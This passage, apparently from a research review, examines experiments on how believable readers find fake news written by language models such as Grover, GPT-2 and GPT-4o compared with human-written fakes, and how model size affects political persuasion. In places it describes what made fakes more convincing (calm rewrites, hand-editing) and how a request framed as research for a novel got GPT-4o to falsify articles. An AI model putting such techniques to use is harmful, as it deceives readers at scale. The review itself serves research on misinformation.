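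### Grover's propaganda and the originals

Zellers and colleagues took news from seven mainstream outlets, including the *Guardian*, Reuters and *USA Today*, and propaganda from five sites with a record of spreading it or other misinformation, such as Infowars and Natural News. The largest Grover model generated counterparts to both kinds of article, making four classes of 100 articles each. Three workers rated each article from 1 to 3 on three questions.

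| Question | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the style consistent? | Sounds like an online news source | Some awkward or strange sentences | Reads as if a madman wrote it |
| Does the content make sense? | Reads coherently | Unclear in places | Almost no idea what the author means |
| Does it read as if it comes from a trustworthy source? | Could come from a source the rater would trust | Something seems a bit fishy | Seems to come from an unreliable source |

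On the last question, the original propaganda averaged 2.19 and Grover's version averaged 2.42. If no rating would have changed by more than one step between versions, the gain of 0.23 means that about 23 more ratings in every 100 rose than fell. The reported p-value of 0.01, if exact, implies a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.40 for the gain, so the improvement was probably real but may have been tiny. By contrast, Grover's ordinary news scored lower than the journalists' news.

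The two results are consistent because the human texts differ more from each other than Grover's do. A generator whose articles always scored 2.4 would rate below good reporting and above a careless hoax, even though the quality of its writing stayed the same. Grover was also trained on thousands of news sites, most of them presumably more sober than Infowars, so it would tend to write about a propagandist's topic in a style closer to ordinary news.

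One pair of articles about fluoride shows how this can happen. The Natural News original, which calls the government's research "sham studies" and is interrupted by an advertisement for colloidal silver mouthwash, scored 1.7 for trustworthiness. Grover's version, which cites the US Geological Survey and concedes that most studies found nothing so alarming, scored 2.7. It scored higher even though it warns against "over-medicating the fluoride vaccine", and no such vaccine exists. Each article had only three raters, but the pair suggests that removing the ranting and the advertising can be enough to raise a score.

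Propaganda that makes a concession to the other side, as Grover's article does, may sound more trustworthy because it is less like propaganda. To check whether Grover was straying from its instructions, Zellers and colleagues had workers rate how well each article's body matched its headline, again from 1 to 3. Human propaganda averaged 2.85 and Grover's 2.64. Grover's articles were mostly on topic, but they trailed human propaganda on this rating by nearly as much as they led it in trustworthiness.

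The fluoride pair also shows a possible flaw in the comparison. Grover wrote its version in the style of the *Huffington Post*, one of the mainstream outlets in the study, and rewrote the headline to match. If the researchers did the same with other propaganda articles, some of the gain came from switching to a more respectable outlet. A propagandist could make the same switch, so the result would still matter in practice, but it would be weaker evidence of how well Grover writes in the original site's style.

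Grover, with 1.5 billion parameters, already wrote fake news that seemed more trustworthy than a hoax site's, so an LLM that does the same is not an advance. Grover's articles still fell short of good journalism. The Swiss experiment by Gilardi and colleagues suggests that a later model closed this gap, since readers gave ChatGPT's political news and journalists' news practically equal credibility ratings. The comparison is loose because the Swiss readers saw only about 150 words of each article, while Grover had to stay plausible for a full one.

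### GPT-2 and the *New York Times*

Kreps and colleagues began with a stronger human text, a *New York Times* report from May 2019 in which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protests against the American seizure of the cargo ship *Wise Honest*. GPT-2 models with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters continued the report from its opening. The study's *Appendix* (2020) reports that about 500 participants were recruited for each model size through Amazon Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2019. Each person read either the original or one of eleven GPT-2 versions and rated it very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible.

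GPT-2 had two advantages in this test. Its versions kept the first paragraph or two of the *Times* report, so people were partly rating professional journalism. To imitate a propagandist with decent English and some spare time, the researchers also discarded drafts with bad grammar, wrong facts or a wandering subject. One draft, for example, moved from North Korea to a long passage about Easter cake.

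The selection seems to have been looser than that description suggests. The *Appendix* gives examples of errors that the team filtered out, including a congressman who chairs a nonexistent committee and the claim that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. But both errors appear in the smallest model's texts that it lists as shown to readers, so either the filter let them through or the list is wrong.

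According to the published abstract, people are largely incapable of distinguishing GPT-2's text from human text. The first two experiments don't fully support this conclusion, because their questionnaires covered how credible the story was and whether the reader would share it, but not who wrote it. A reader who found a story somewhat credible may still have suspected that a machine wrote it.

The second experiment, with 1,506 people, used *Huffington Post*, Associated Press and Fox News stories about migrant caravans. The largest GPT-2 model continued the first sentence of each story. Two people ranked its drafts for grammar, style, facts and coherence, and the researchers used the best. Even these contained odd details. The Associated Press continuation ends with the Ukrainian president holding a meeting, and the Fox continuation mentions law enforcement officers inside NASA.

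Some participants saw GPT-2's story under a warning that it might contain false information and AI-generated content. Democrats rated the GPT-2 stories as less credible than Republicans did, and the warning affected Democrats more. People who read news online at least daily were also harder to convince. The wording of each story stayed the same, so credibility scores depend on the readers and the labelling as well as the text.

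### Larger models without an editor

For the third experiment, in October 2019, Kreps and colleagues stopped choosing the best drafts. Each GPT-2 model wrote 300 stories, and a short program removed advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences. The researchers then randomly chose 200 stories per model and gave each reader a different one. This design measures typical output much better than the first experiment, which relied on eleven texts. OpenAI published the average scores when it released the largest GPT-2 that November.

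| GPT-2 model | Readers | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 203 | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 199 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 207 | 6.91 |

The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as a reason it was more inclined to release the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this as diminishing returns to larger models from the standpoint of human detection. OpenAI had an interest in the result. It gave the researchers early access to GPT-2, and Miles Brundage, who wrote the credibility study with two others, worked there.

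The evidence for diminishing returns was weak. If individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, then with about 200 readers per model the 0.19-point gain would have a margin of error of about 0.4. The true gain could therefore have been nearly 0.6, almost as large as the 0.65 from the previous step. Failing to detect a gain is also weak evidence about models a hundred times larger, which arrived the next year.

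The *Appendix* compares the full distributions of scores as well as the averages. It finds no detectable difference between the two larger models (p = 0.96) but a very large one between each of them and the smallest model. At one point on the scale, the share of readers who gave that score or lower was 61 percentage points higher for the smallest model than for the 774-million-parameter model. This is hard to reconcile with average scores only 0.65 points apart, unless most scores fell within a narrow range. The smallest model was probably less credible, but it is doubtful how much less.

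### Grover and the *Times*, with pictures

Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020), in *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, repeated the trustworthiness test with articles that looked more like a news page. They took *New York Times* articles from 2010 to 2018, with their photographs and captions, and used Grover to write replacement articles and another program to write replacement captions. Mechanical Turk workers rated all four combinations of real or generated articles and captions, always with real photographs.

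Human-written articles got the highest ratings for overall trustworthiness, but Tan and colleagues call the differences marginal. This agrees with the earlier finding that Grover's ordinary news scored below journalists' news. The result differs from Grover's success on propaganda because this test included no propaganda, and so no weak human articles for comparison.

The pictures make the small gap harder to explain. A genuine photograph and caption may lend credibility to a generated article, or they may distract workers from the text. Workers also disagreed widely about whether the pictures matched the text, perhaps because news photographs are often only loosely related to the story. Some of the *Times* articles may also have been in Grover's training data, which started in December 2016, and that would have helped Grover.

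The generated articles still contained obvious mistakes. In one baseball report, the St. Louis Cardinals field one player, Colby Rasmus, at centre field, right field and first base. A reader who follows baseball would notice, but the report otherwise reads like an ordinary account of a game.

### What a credibility rating leaves open

A reader can think that Grover's fluoride article could come from a trusted source and still not believe it. A high credibility rating for fake news is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many readers believed the article.

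Asking about accuracy separately doesn't solve this. In the third GPT-2 experiment, people also rated how believable and accurate the story was and how clearly it explained the event. Their answers were closely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures the consistency of answers to several questions, was between 0.80 and 0.84 for each model. That consistency helps if the goal is one dependable score, but most readers couldn't check an invented diplomat's quotation, so their accuracy ratings probably mostly reflected the same general impression as their other ratings.

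Content ratings have a similar weakness. In the other pair of rated articles that Zellers and colleagues print, Grover's imitation of a *Guardian* story refers to "Brexit-free member states" that are preparing to leave the European Union. Raters gave it full marks for style and content. For content, they only had to judge whether the article made sense, and fluent political prose apparently made sense to them even where the facts were impossible.

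These ratings also cannot show whether Grover or GPT-2 was more convincing, because the raters answered different questions about different articles. Grover's raters judged whether rewritten propaganda sounded like a trusted source, while GPT-2's raters judged whether uncurated stories were credible. The scores look almost identical, with Grover's 2.42 lying 71% of the way from 1 to 3 and the largest GPT-2 scoring 6.91 out of 10, but different questions or articles could easily have produced different numbers.

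### Was Grover's power to fool readers properly tested?

Maronikolakis, Schutze and Stevenson (2020) write in *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers* that the Grover paper's human evaluation was lacking and that nobody had thoroughly explored Grover's potential to fool readers. Their criticism is fair about the choice of outcome, because Zellers and colleagues headed their results with the statement that Grover's propaganda easily fools humans, yet their raters never said who had written an article or whether it was true. The criticism is weaker if it concerns scale, since 400 articles with three ratings each is a better sample of texts than most later experiments have had.

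Maronikolakis and colleagues didn't test Grover either. They trained GPT-2 further on headlines from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and asked 124 students and staff at the University of Sheffield to tell the model's headlines from real ones. Participants flagged 47.8% of the generated headlines and 44.1% of the real ones as generated, which gives a d′ of only 0.09. But the headlines average only about seven words, which gave GPT-2 few chances to make mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about whole articles.

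Workers from the marketplace that Tan and colleagues used to collect trust ratings also took part in a direct test of Grover. In three further experiments, people judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. The table leaves out articles with generated captions.

| What readers had | Grover articles flagged | *Times* articles flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, with a hint to compare title and body | 68.8% | 50.8% | 0.47 |
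| Text, pictures and captions, no guidance | 42.7% | 36.0% | 0.17 |
| Text, pictures and captions, after seeing examples | 56.7% | 29.3% | 0.71 |

Without guidance, readers took 57% of Grover's illustrated articles for human work and could barely tell them from *Times* articles. The percentages are consistent with about 150 judgments of each kind of article, which is too few to distinguish a d′ (a measure of how well readers told the two kinds apart) of 0.17 from guessing. When readers saw only the text and were given a hint, they took just 31% of Grover's articles for human work, but part of that drop reflects a greater readiness to answer "machine". The form had two answer options for machine authorship and one for human authorship, and readers also judged half of the real articles to be machine-written.

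The text-only d′ of 0.47 is close to the 0.39 that Clark and colleagues' readers achieved on GPT-2's local news. Grover's articles may have been no harder than GPT-2's to tell from journalists' work, although the hint probably helped readers identify them.

Bogaert, Descampe and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic and Manual Detection of Generated News*, tested generators' weakness in writing about events after their training, which matters particularly for fake news. They asked 30 people to judge ten articles a week for four weeks, half of them written by the smallest Grover model. Some articles covered subjects common in Grover's training data, such as football and the US Senate. Others covered events after its training ended in 2019, including the Covid-19 pandemic and the storming of the US Capitol.

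Readers were clearly more accurate on articles about new events than on articles drawn from the training data. They still recognised human articles more accurately than Grover's. The experiment probably understates what the largest Grover could do. But people who spread fake news usually want to write about current events. The example articles in the original Grover study date from about the time the model's training data ended, so the study's raters judged Grover when that data was still recent.

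## Experiments asking whether LLM-written news is true

Researchers studying LLMs have asked readers directly whether a story was true, which Zellers and colleagues never asked Grover's raters. Two of these experiments had opposite results. In the quiz by Spitale and colleagues, readers believed 11% of GPT-3's false tweets and 8% of the false tweets written by people. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) found the reverse with GPT-4. Their readers believed 36.3% of its false claims about COVID-19 and 49.6% of those from human sources.

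GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-3 but did no better against human writers, which suggests that belief doesn't depend mainly on the model. Most of the disagreement between the studies seems to come from the claims themselves and from who chose them.

### More believable, but no harder to sort

Spitale and colleagues collected true and false tweets from both people and a language model, so their data allow a full calculation of sensitivity and bias. They used 220 tweets on 11 topics, such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, with five true and five false tweets from each source per topic. Each of the 697 readers saw one tweet per topic, shown as a screenshot with a made-up username.

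| | Tweets by people | Tweets by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| False tweets judged false (hit rate) | 92% | 89% |
| True tweets judged false (false-alarm rate) | 28% | 16% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Bias (c) | −0.41 | −0.12 |

Readers believed GPT-3's tweets more often than tweets by people, by 12 points when the tweets were true and three when they were false. They were, if anything, slightly better at separating GPT-3's true tweets from its false ones, but they were much more inclined to answer "false" when a person had written the tweet.

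The three-point gap still helps someone spreading lies, but it is weak evidence about GPT-3 in general. The study used 55 false tweets written by people and 55 by GPT-3. If the share of readers who caught each tweet had a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap would have a margin of error of about four points. Spitale and colleagues report in the preprint that a pilot with 277 people also found a three-point gap, but if it used the same tweets, it can't show whether new ones would give the same result.

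The tweets were also easy to judge. The researchers kept only tweets that two of them had independently classified the same way, and dropped three planned topics because they couldn't find enough clear examples. That left few half-truths, where wording might matter more. When readers catch nine out of ten false items, it is hard to measure whether one writer is more convincing than another.

The same readers could not tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written the tweets. They attributed 37% of GPT-3's tweets and 37% of the human ones to a machine, so their d′ for source detection was zero, compared with about 2 for judging truth on the same tweets. Readers' failure to recognise machine authorship is therefore a poor guide to whether they will believe what the machine wrote. They suspected a machine somewhat more often when a tweet was false (40%) than when it was true (about 33%), regardless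 of the real author.

A much larger experiment found the same pattern with a later model. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. The researchers chose true and false stories about the Russo-Ukrainian war, then gave GPT-4o each headline and asked for a similar title, a short text with more detail, and a picture. Each person saw eight items, two of each kind and never both versions of the same story, and rated them on a four-point scale from "does not seem real at all" to "completely real".

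| | Human version | GPT-4o version |
|---|---|---|
| True stories | about 2.57 | 2.63 |
| False stories | 2.12 | about 2.18 |

GPT-4o's versions scored about 0.06 points higher than the human versions, whether the story was true or false. Readers distinguished true stories from false ones about equally well in both sets. After adjusting for differences among readers, the gap between true and false stories was 0.50 standard deviations for the human versions and 0.51 for GPT-4o's. Whether a story was true affected its score about six times as much as who wrote it. The researchers had predicted that people would believe the AI versions less.

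Stefkovics and Gere report standard errors of only 0.01 standard deviations, but their model includes variation among readers and countries, not among stories. The paper reports 24 items, six of each kind, although its description of how the researchers made them implies 32. If GPT-4o's advantage varied by 0.2 points between stories, the margin of error on the average would be at least 0.1, and the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. A large advantage for either author is unlikely, at least for items like these.

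Despite its size, the experiment is also not a very direct test of GPT-4o's prose. Local experts translated every item from English, so most participants read GPT-4o's stories in a translator's words. The AI versions had synthetic pictures and the human ones had photographs, so participants rated text and image together. Because GPT-4o worked from only a headline, some of its "true" items may contain invented details.

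### Who chose the lie

Bashardoust and colleagues showed 988 Americans 20 short false claims about COVID-19 without telling them that the claims were false or that an AI had written some of them. People had written ten of the claims, which the researchers took from the fact-checking websites Snopes and PolitiFact and from an earlier study of fake news. GPT-4 wrote the other ten in response to a one-line request for an incorrect statement about COVID-19.

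The human-written and GPT-4 items differ in their claims as well as their authorship. One human-written item reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency has proposed martial law to contain the virus. Readers can't reject this from general knowledge because it describes a specific event that might have happened. GPT-4's examples include the claims that the vaccine causes infertility and that COVID-19 is less deadly than the flu, which health authorities had been refuting for years. GPT-4 had to generate its own falsehoods, while at least some of the human-written ones had already attracted enough attention for fact-checkers to investigate them.

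Bashardoust and colleagues explain their disagreement with Spitale and colleagues differently. They suggest that people's tweets contain grammatical errors, which readers take as a sign of falsehood, whereas news is usually free of errors whoever writes it. This could well explain why readers rejected so many true tweets by people. But it doesn't explain why GPT-4 was 13 points behind, because removing the errors would only take away the machine's advantage.

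Ten claims per author is also a small sample. If the share of people who believed each claim had a standard deviation of 15 points across claims, the 13.3-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with only the PolitiFact claims and only the Snopes claims, but one of those analyses had two human items and the other had four. The test included no true claims, so nobody can calculate readers' sensitivity or bias.

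Almost every participant (98.9%) believed at least one of GPT-4's claims. That is the share we would expect if each participant had ten chances to be fooled, each with an independent probability of 36.3%.

People were about equally willing to share human-written claims (11.6%) and GPT-4's (11.9%), even though they believed the human-written ones more. Belief and willingness to share were only weakly correlated (0.16). In the European study, too, truth affected willingness to share less than it affected belief, and the author made almost no difference. Making a false claim more believable may therefore not make it spread further.

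### Rewriting the same story

To isolate the effect of the writing, an experiment has to keep the false claim the same and change the words. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, came closest to doing this. They took political stories that PolitiFact had found false and had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, produce new versions in several ways. They also had it write false items from scratch. Ten Mechanical Turk workers labelled each item "factual" or "nonfactual" from their own impressions.

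| What the workers read | Share they judged false |
|---|---|
| Original human-written stories | 40.7% |
| ChatGPT's paraphrases | 38.4% |
| Rewrites in a serious, calm and informative style | 24.2% |
| News that ChatGPT expanded from a false statement | 21.4% |
| True stories that ChatGPT altered | 34.3% |
| Misinformation of a requested type or subject | 33.2% |
| Misinformation with no further instructions | 21.8% |
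| "A piece of news", with no request for falsehood | 9.6% |

Paraphrasing a hoax with ChatGPT made little difference to how often workers caught it. The rates for originals and paraphrases differ by 2.3 points, which could be chance given how much the ten workers' individual scores vary. Asking ChatGPT to make the story more convincing, in a calm and informative style, lowered the share that workers caught by 16.5 points, and nine of the ten did worse on these rewrites than on the originals. A similar effect may explain why raters trusted Grover's sober version of the fluoride article more than the original.

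The claims weren't perfectly constant, however. To check that the meaning had survived, Chen and Shu converted the texts into embeddings, numerical summaries of meaning, and found that the old and new versions mostly overlapped. This check could easily miss the loss of one absurd sentence, and cutting such a sentence could make a story more convincing. The workers also read separate random samples of originals and rewrites from the same pool of stories, so the two samples didn't necessarily cover the same stories.

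When asked for "a piece of news", ChatGPT invented stories without any human lie to build on, and workers flagged fewer than one in ten. Invented claims are evidently not always less convincing than debunked ones, which complicates the explanation of GPT-4's weak COVID-19 claims. A request for an incorrect statement tends to produce a well-known error, while a request for news produces names, dates and events that few readers have reason to doubt.

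All the items in this test were false, so it doesn't show how many real reports the workers would have flagged. If they would have called 10% of genuine news false, the 9.6% they flagged here would mean they couldn't tell invented news from real news. A calm style might have made them more willing to believe true stories too, as GPT-3's wording seems to have done with tweets. Each worker judged roughly 650 items, and Loth and colleagues saw judgments deteriorate after about 30. But readers in that study increasingly answered "fake" as they tired, so fatigue doesn't obviously explain why Chen and Shu's workers accepted so much.

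ChatGPT agreed to all 100 test requests to rewrite a story but to only five of 100 requests for misinformation with no further instructions. Its safety training made it refuse requests based on their wording and did not enable it to recognize that the passage a user wanted to polish was false.

### False details inside a true report

A propagandist can also change part of a true report. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) had GPT-4o do this to ten South African news articles. They presented the request as research for a novel and told the model to keep the original tone and length. In one original article, a police commissioner accuses senior colleagues of links to a drug syndicate. GPT-4o's version adds unnamed insiders who attribute the accusation to a personal vendetta, and critics who question the commissioner's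 credibility.

The 89 participants, 56 of them South African, rated all 20 articles from 1 ("definitely fake") to 5 ("definitely true"). Schlippe and colleagues report how far the average rating was from the ideal rating of 5 for a true article or 1 for a false one. The result is clearer when these distances are converted back into ratings.

| Readers | True articles | GPT-4o's false versions |
|---|---|---|
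| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 |
| All | 3.26 | 3.38 |

Readers rated the false versions slightly higher than the true articles. The difference is small, and with ten stories it could easily be chance. There's no sign that people could tell the two apart, even though each person read both versions of every story, which should have made the added material easier to notice.

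The researchers conclude that South Africans were better at recognising true news about their country and worse at recognising fakes. The paper also raises a simpler explanation, that South Africans trusted everything more. Greater trust would move their ratings closer to the ideal answer for true articles and further from it for false ones, even if they were no better or worse at telling the two apart.

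GPT-4o's additions are hard to spot because they don't contradict anything a reader is likely to know. Most of the article remains true, and political reporting often quotes anonymous insiders with cynical theories. But the experiment included no false versions written by people, so it can't show whether GPT-4o did this better than a human propagandist would have.

### What human authors add

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote a prompt and used the output, but people who want to deceive can keep working on the text. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind *MegaFake*) studied this through a competition at Penn State University. In spring 2024, 110 students and staff used LLMs, mostly ChatGPT, to write 252 fake stories, with prizes of up to $500. Another 84 people, nearly all students,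 each judged nine of the fakes and nine real stories without using the internet.

The human judges recognised about 60% of the fakes. Wang and colleagues don't state the equivalent figure for real stories in the text, but GPT-4o, given the same task, did 68% better than the judges on real news. Even if GPT-4o scored 100%, the judges scored at most about 60%. Their sensitivity was no higher than about 0.5, compared with roughly 2 for the readers of tweets.

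The organisers made the task harder by deliberately choosing strange real stories. However, every real story had a picture and only a quarter of the fakes did, which gave the judges a clue. The judges also knew that fakes were present and tended to answer "fake", so some of the 60% reflects general suspicion.

This is the best evidence in the group on what a human adds, because the creators described how they had worked. Nearly half began with a false statement and had the LLM expand it. About a fifth asked for repeated revisions, with instructions such as "make it more believable", and a similar share added fake quotations or citations. These techniques didn't make the stories much harder to detect. Judges caught 65% of the text-only stories made with repeated prompting and 63% of those with fake quotations or citations, compared with about 66% of text-only stories overall.

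Editing by hand looked more effective. Some creators replaced unnatural phrases, implausible names and unrealistic places in the LLM's draft, and judges caught only 38% of these stories. That percentage matches five stories out of 13, with each verdict apparently decided by majority vote among three judges, so the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 64%. It's also the most striking result among 11 strategies, and one of them was likely to stand out by chance. People who choose to edit may also write better fake news to begin with.

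Even so, the result is plausible. Chen and Shu's instruction to be more convincing worked on hoaxes written by people, which often have an obvious tone that a model can correct. The competition's stories were already in an LLM's even, informative prose, so such an instruction had less to improve. A person can fix errors the model misses, such as a street that isn't in the town. GPT-4o detected ten of the same 13 stories, so the edits that fooled people mostly didn't prevent detection by the model.

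### Reasons behind a verdict

A verdict of "true" doesn't reveal what persuaded the reader. Sun and colleagues tried to find out by scoring fake health articles on six measures, each from 0 to 1:

- **Correctness:** whether the article looks like fake news, so a low score means it deceived the evaluators.
- **Neutrality:** whether it has a neutral tone or uses emotive words.
- **Informativeness:** whether it supports its claims with specific cases, including names, places and numbers.
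- **Consistency:** whether it has one main idea or wanders between several.
- **Intention:** whether the changes to the original seem to serve a malicious purpose.
- **Detail:** how much of the original article's theme has changed.

Evaluators judged the last two measures after learning that the article was fake and comparing it with its source. These two describe the article as a forgery, unlike the other measures, which describe how it reads.

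Correctness ranged from 0.13 to 0.56 across the eight groups of articles, and neutrality was high throughout, from 0.88 to 1. The groups that evaluators found more consistent tended to deceive them more often (the correlation between consistency and correctness was about −0.6). More neutral groups tended to deceive them less often, which conflicts with Chen and Shu's result for calm rewrites. With only eight groups, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

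Two evaluators per article are too few to support finer conclusions. The number of judgments is also unclear, because most of the correctness scores are multiples of 1/32, which the reported 20 judgments per group wouldn't normally produce. The test included only ten real articles and none of the 469 human-written fakes the researchers had collected. The measures deserve a larger trial because they could show whether readers believe LLM news because of its tone, its details or its coherence.

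### Which explanation fits the disagreement

The table lists the experiments by the age of the model. "Caught" means that readers judged a false item to be false.

| Study | Model | Items | Human comparison | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3 | Tweets on science and health | Users' tweets on the same topics | False tweets caught: 89% for GPT-3, 92% for people | LLM slightly more believable, true or false |
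| Chen and Shu | GPT-3.5 | Rewritten political hoaxes | The original hoaxes | Caught: 24% of calm rewrites, 38% of paraphrases, 41% of originals | LLM more believable when told to sound calm |
| Sun and colleagues | Several, including GPT-4 | Health articles | No fakes by people | Caught: 13–56%, depending on the group | No comparison possible |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | GPT-4 | One-line COVID-19 claims | Claims mostly from fact-checkers | Believed: 36% for GPT-4, 50% for people | People more believable |
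| Wang and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT | Stories by people using LLMs | No fakes by people alone | Caught: about 60% | No comparison possible |
| Schlippe and colleagues | GPT-4o | Altered South African articles | No fakes by people | Average rating: 3.38 for fakes, 3.26 for true articles | Readers couldn't tell them apart |
| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o | Short illustrated war news | The same stories | Average rating of fakes: 2.18 for GPT-4o, 2.12 for people | Almost no difference |

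Only four of these experiments compare falsehoods written by an LLM with falsehoods written by people. Loth and colleagues also collected truth ratings for human and machine fragments. The scores mostly overlapped, but very few of the fragments were human-written.

The length of the items doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Bashardoust and colleagues contrast tweets with news, but their own items are single sentences short enough to tweet. The LLM did better with tweets and rewritten political stories, and worse with one-line claims. Nobody has tested whether a reasonable number of readers believe full-length human fakes more or less than LLM ones, so either could still be more convincing in longer texts.

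Whether the compared texts made the same claims fits the results better. In the European study and in Chen and Shu's rewrites, a person supplied the falsehood, and readers believed the LLM's version at least as often. Spitale and colleagues matched the topics but not the claims, and found a small advantage for GPT-3. GPT-4 did worse only when it chose its own falsehoods and these were compared with ones that had already attracted an audience.

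This explanation rests on four experiments. The only exception among them used ten claims per author, so chance in the selection of claims could have produced much of its gap. An experimenter could check by having GPT-4 reword the human claims and a person reword GPT-4's. If readers' belief depended on the claim and not on who worded it, the apparent human advantage would come from the choice of claims.

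None of the experiments told readers which items came from an LLM, and doing so would change the comparison. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that labeling AI-generated headlines as such lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.12 points on a six-point scale, or about 2% of the scale's range. GPT-4o's advantage in the European study was roughly the same size.

### Why the results don't continue the ratings of 2019

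These results can't be combined with the Grover and GPT-2 ratings to show a trend. Grover's propaganda scored 71% of the way up its trustworthiness scale, while GPT-4o's fake war news scored about 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 4, or 39% of the way up. Reading these scores as a trend would lead to the absurd conclusion that machine-written fake news became far less convincing in six years.

Ratings of the human-written fakes in the same two studies fell by nearly as much, from 60% of the way up the scale to 37%, and human propagandists presumably hadn't become less skilled. The drop comes from differences in the questions and the material. Grover's raters judged whether a full article sounded trustworthy, while the European raters judged whether a short item about a war was real.

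Comparing each model with its human baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the baselines differ. Grover's text scored higher than human propaganda by about 12% of the scale, and GPT-4o's scored higher than human fakes by about 2%. But Grover was compared with ranting propaganda sites, while GPT-4o was compared with short items that researchers had selected or written for the experiment, which left less room for improvement.

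The LLM results can't establish a trend either. Readers separated GPT-3's true and false tweets with a d′ of about 2.2. With GPT-4o, the gap was about half a standard deviation for war news and zero for the altered South African articles. The last two results come from the same model, so the difference between them comes from the stories, the readers and how the researchers made the fakes. Differences of that size would hide almost any effect of a better model.

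Readers have also become more familiar with generative AI. Few people had used a text generator when Zellers and colleagues collected their ratings, whereas 62 of the 84 judges at Penn State used generative AI at least once a week. None of these truth tests included GPT-2 or Grover, and the newest model in any of them is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. How often readers would believe fake news from 2026 models is unknown.

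## Experiments on model size and change of opinion

Most of the truth tests used a single model, so they can't show whether larger models write more convincing fake news. Researchers who study political persuasion have compared models of different sizes by measuring how much their texts change readers' opinions.

### One message from each of 24 models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 language models in spring 2024. Twenty-two were open models from five families, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models of the time whose sizes are secret. The researchers assumed that each had 300 billion parameters. They gave every open model the same extra training on 10,000 examples of instructions and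 answers, so that differences in training would not obscure the effect of size.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, for a total of 720. The 25,982 American participants each got one question. Three-quarters of them read a message by a model, 5% read one by a person, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.

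A message from a model of average size moved opinion 5.8 points towards its conclusion. The effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(N)

Multiplying N by ten adds 1.26 × 2.30, or 2.9 points, whatever the starting size. Going from 10 to 100 billion parameters therefore adds only as much as going from 1 to 10 billion, which is why the researchers speak of diminishing returns. On this curve, going from the largest GPT-2 to GPT-3 would add about six points, as much as the whole effect of an average model. This estimate is rough because the experiment included neither model, and its small models had been trained to follow instructions, while GPT-2 in 2019 had not.

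A gain of 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size is not negligible. The claim that the leading models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones rests instead on direct comparisons, in which neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo did significantly better than Qwen1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. But only about 350 people read the messages of each of the 14 smallest models, including Qwen1.5-7B. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on such a comparison would be about three points, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

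The researchers also fitted curves of other shapes. A log-logistic curve, which rises and then approaches a ceiling, fitted best. It implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would gain only 1.25 points over one with 300 billion. A power law, which never levels off, implies a gain of perhaps 5 points. When the researchers used the curves to predict results for a model left out of the fit, the average error was 1.40 points for the log-logistic curve and 1.51 for the power law, so the data favour a ceiling only slightly. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the study, reports that messages on affirmative action had small effects that soon levelled off as model size increased, while messages on veterans' healthcare had larger effects that kept growing for longer.

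Persuasiveness varied more between individual messages than between models, even after accounting for model size: the standard deviations were 3.4 and 1.0 points. With that much variation between messages, the best of three would on average be 2.9 points more persuasive than a typical one, the same gain as from using a model ten times as large. But a propagandist might need to test the messages on readers to find out which was best.

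### Once a text is coherent

To find out why larger models persuaded people better, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for each of three things:

- mostly correct spelling, punctuation and grammar
- keeping mostly to the assigned issue
- arguing mostly for the assigned side

The researchers call the total score, from 0 to 3, task completion. GPT-4 did most of the scoring, after its scores matched the researchers' on 96% of trial judgments. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated effect on opinion, while persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict it either.

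This suggests that size helps mainly by preventing serious failures, such as the incoherent and off-topic messages the 70-million-parameter model produced. The experiment gives little evidence that further size makes a text more persuasive once it is readable and argues the right point. This fits the finding that Flan-T5 was much better at passing for human than T5, a model of the same size.

The score is too crude to show how much smaller errors matter. A message can get the maximum score despite a few wrong plurals, a commonsense error or an invented statistic. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already have the maximum, so the score can't show any further improvement in their writing. No one added or removed errors at random, and larger models may also have improved in ways that the researchers didn't measure.

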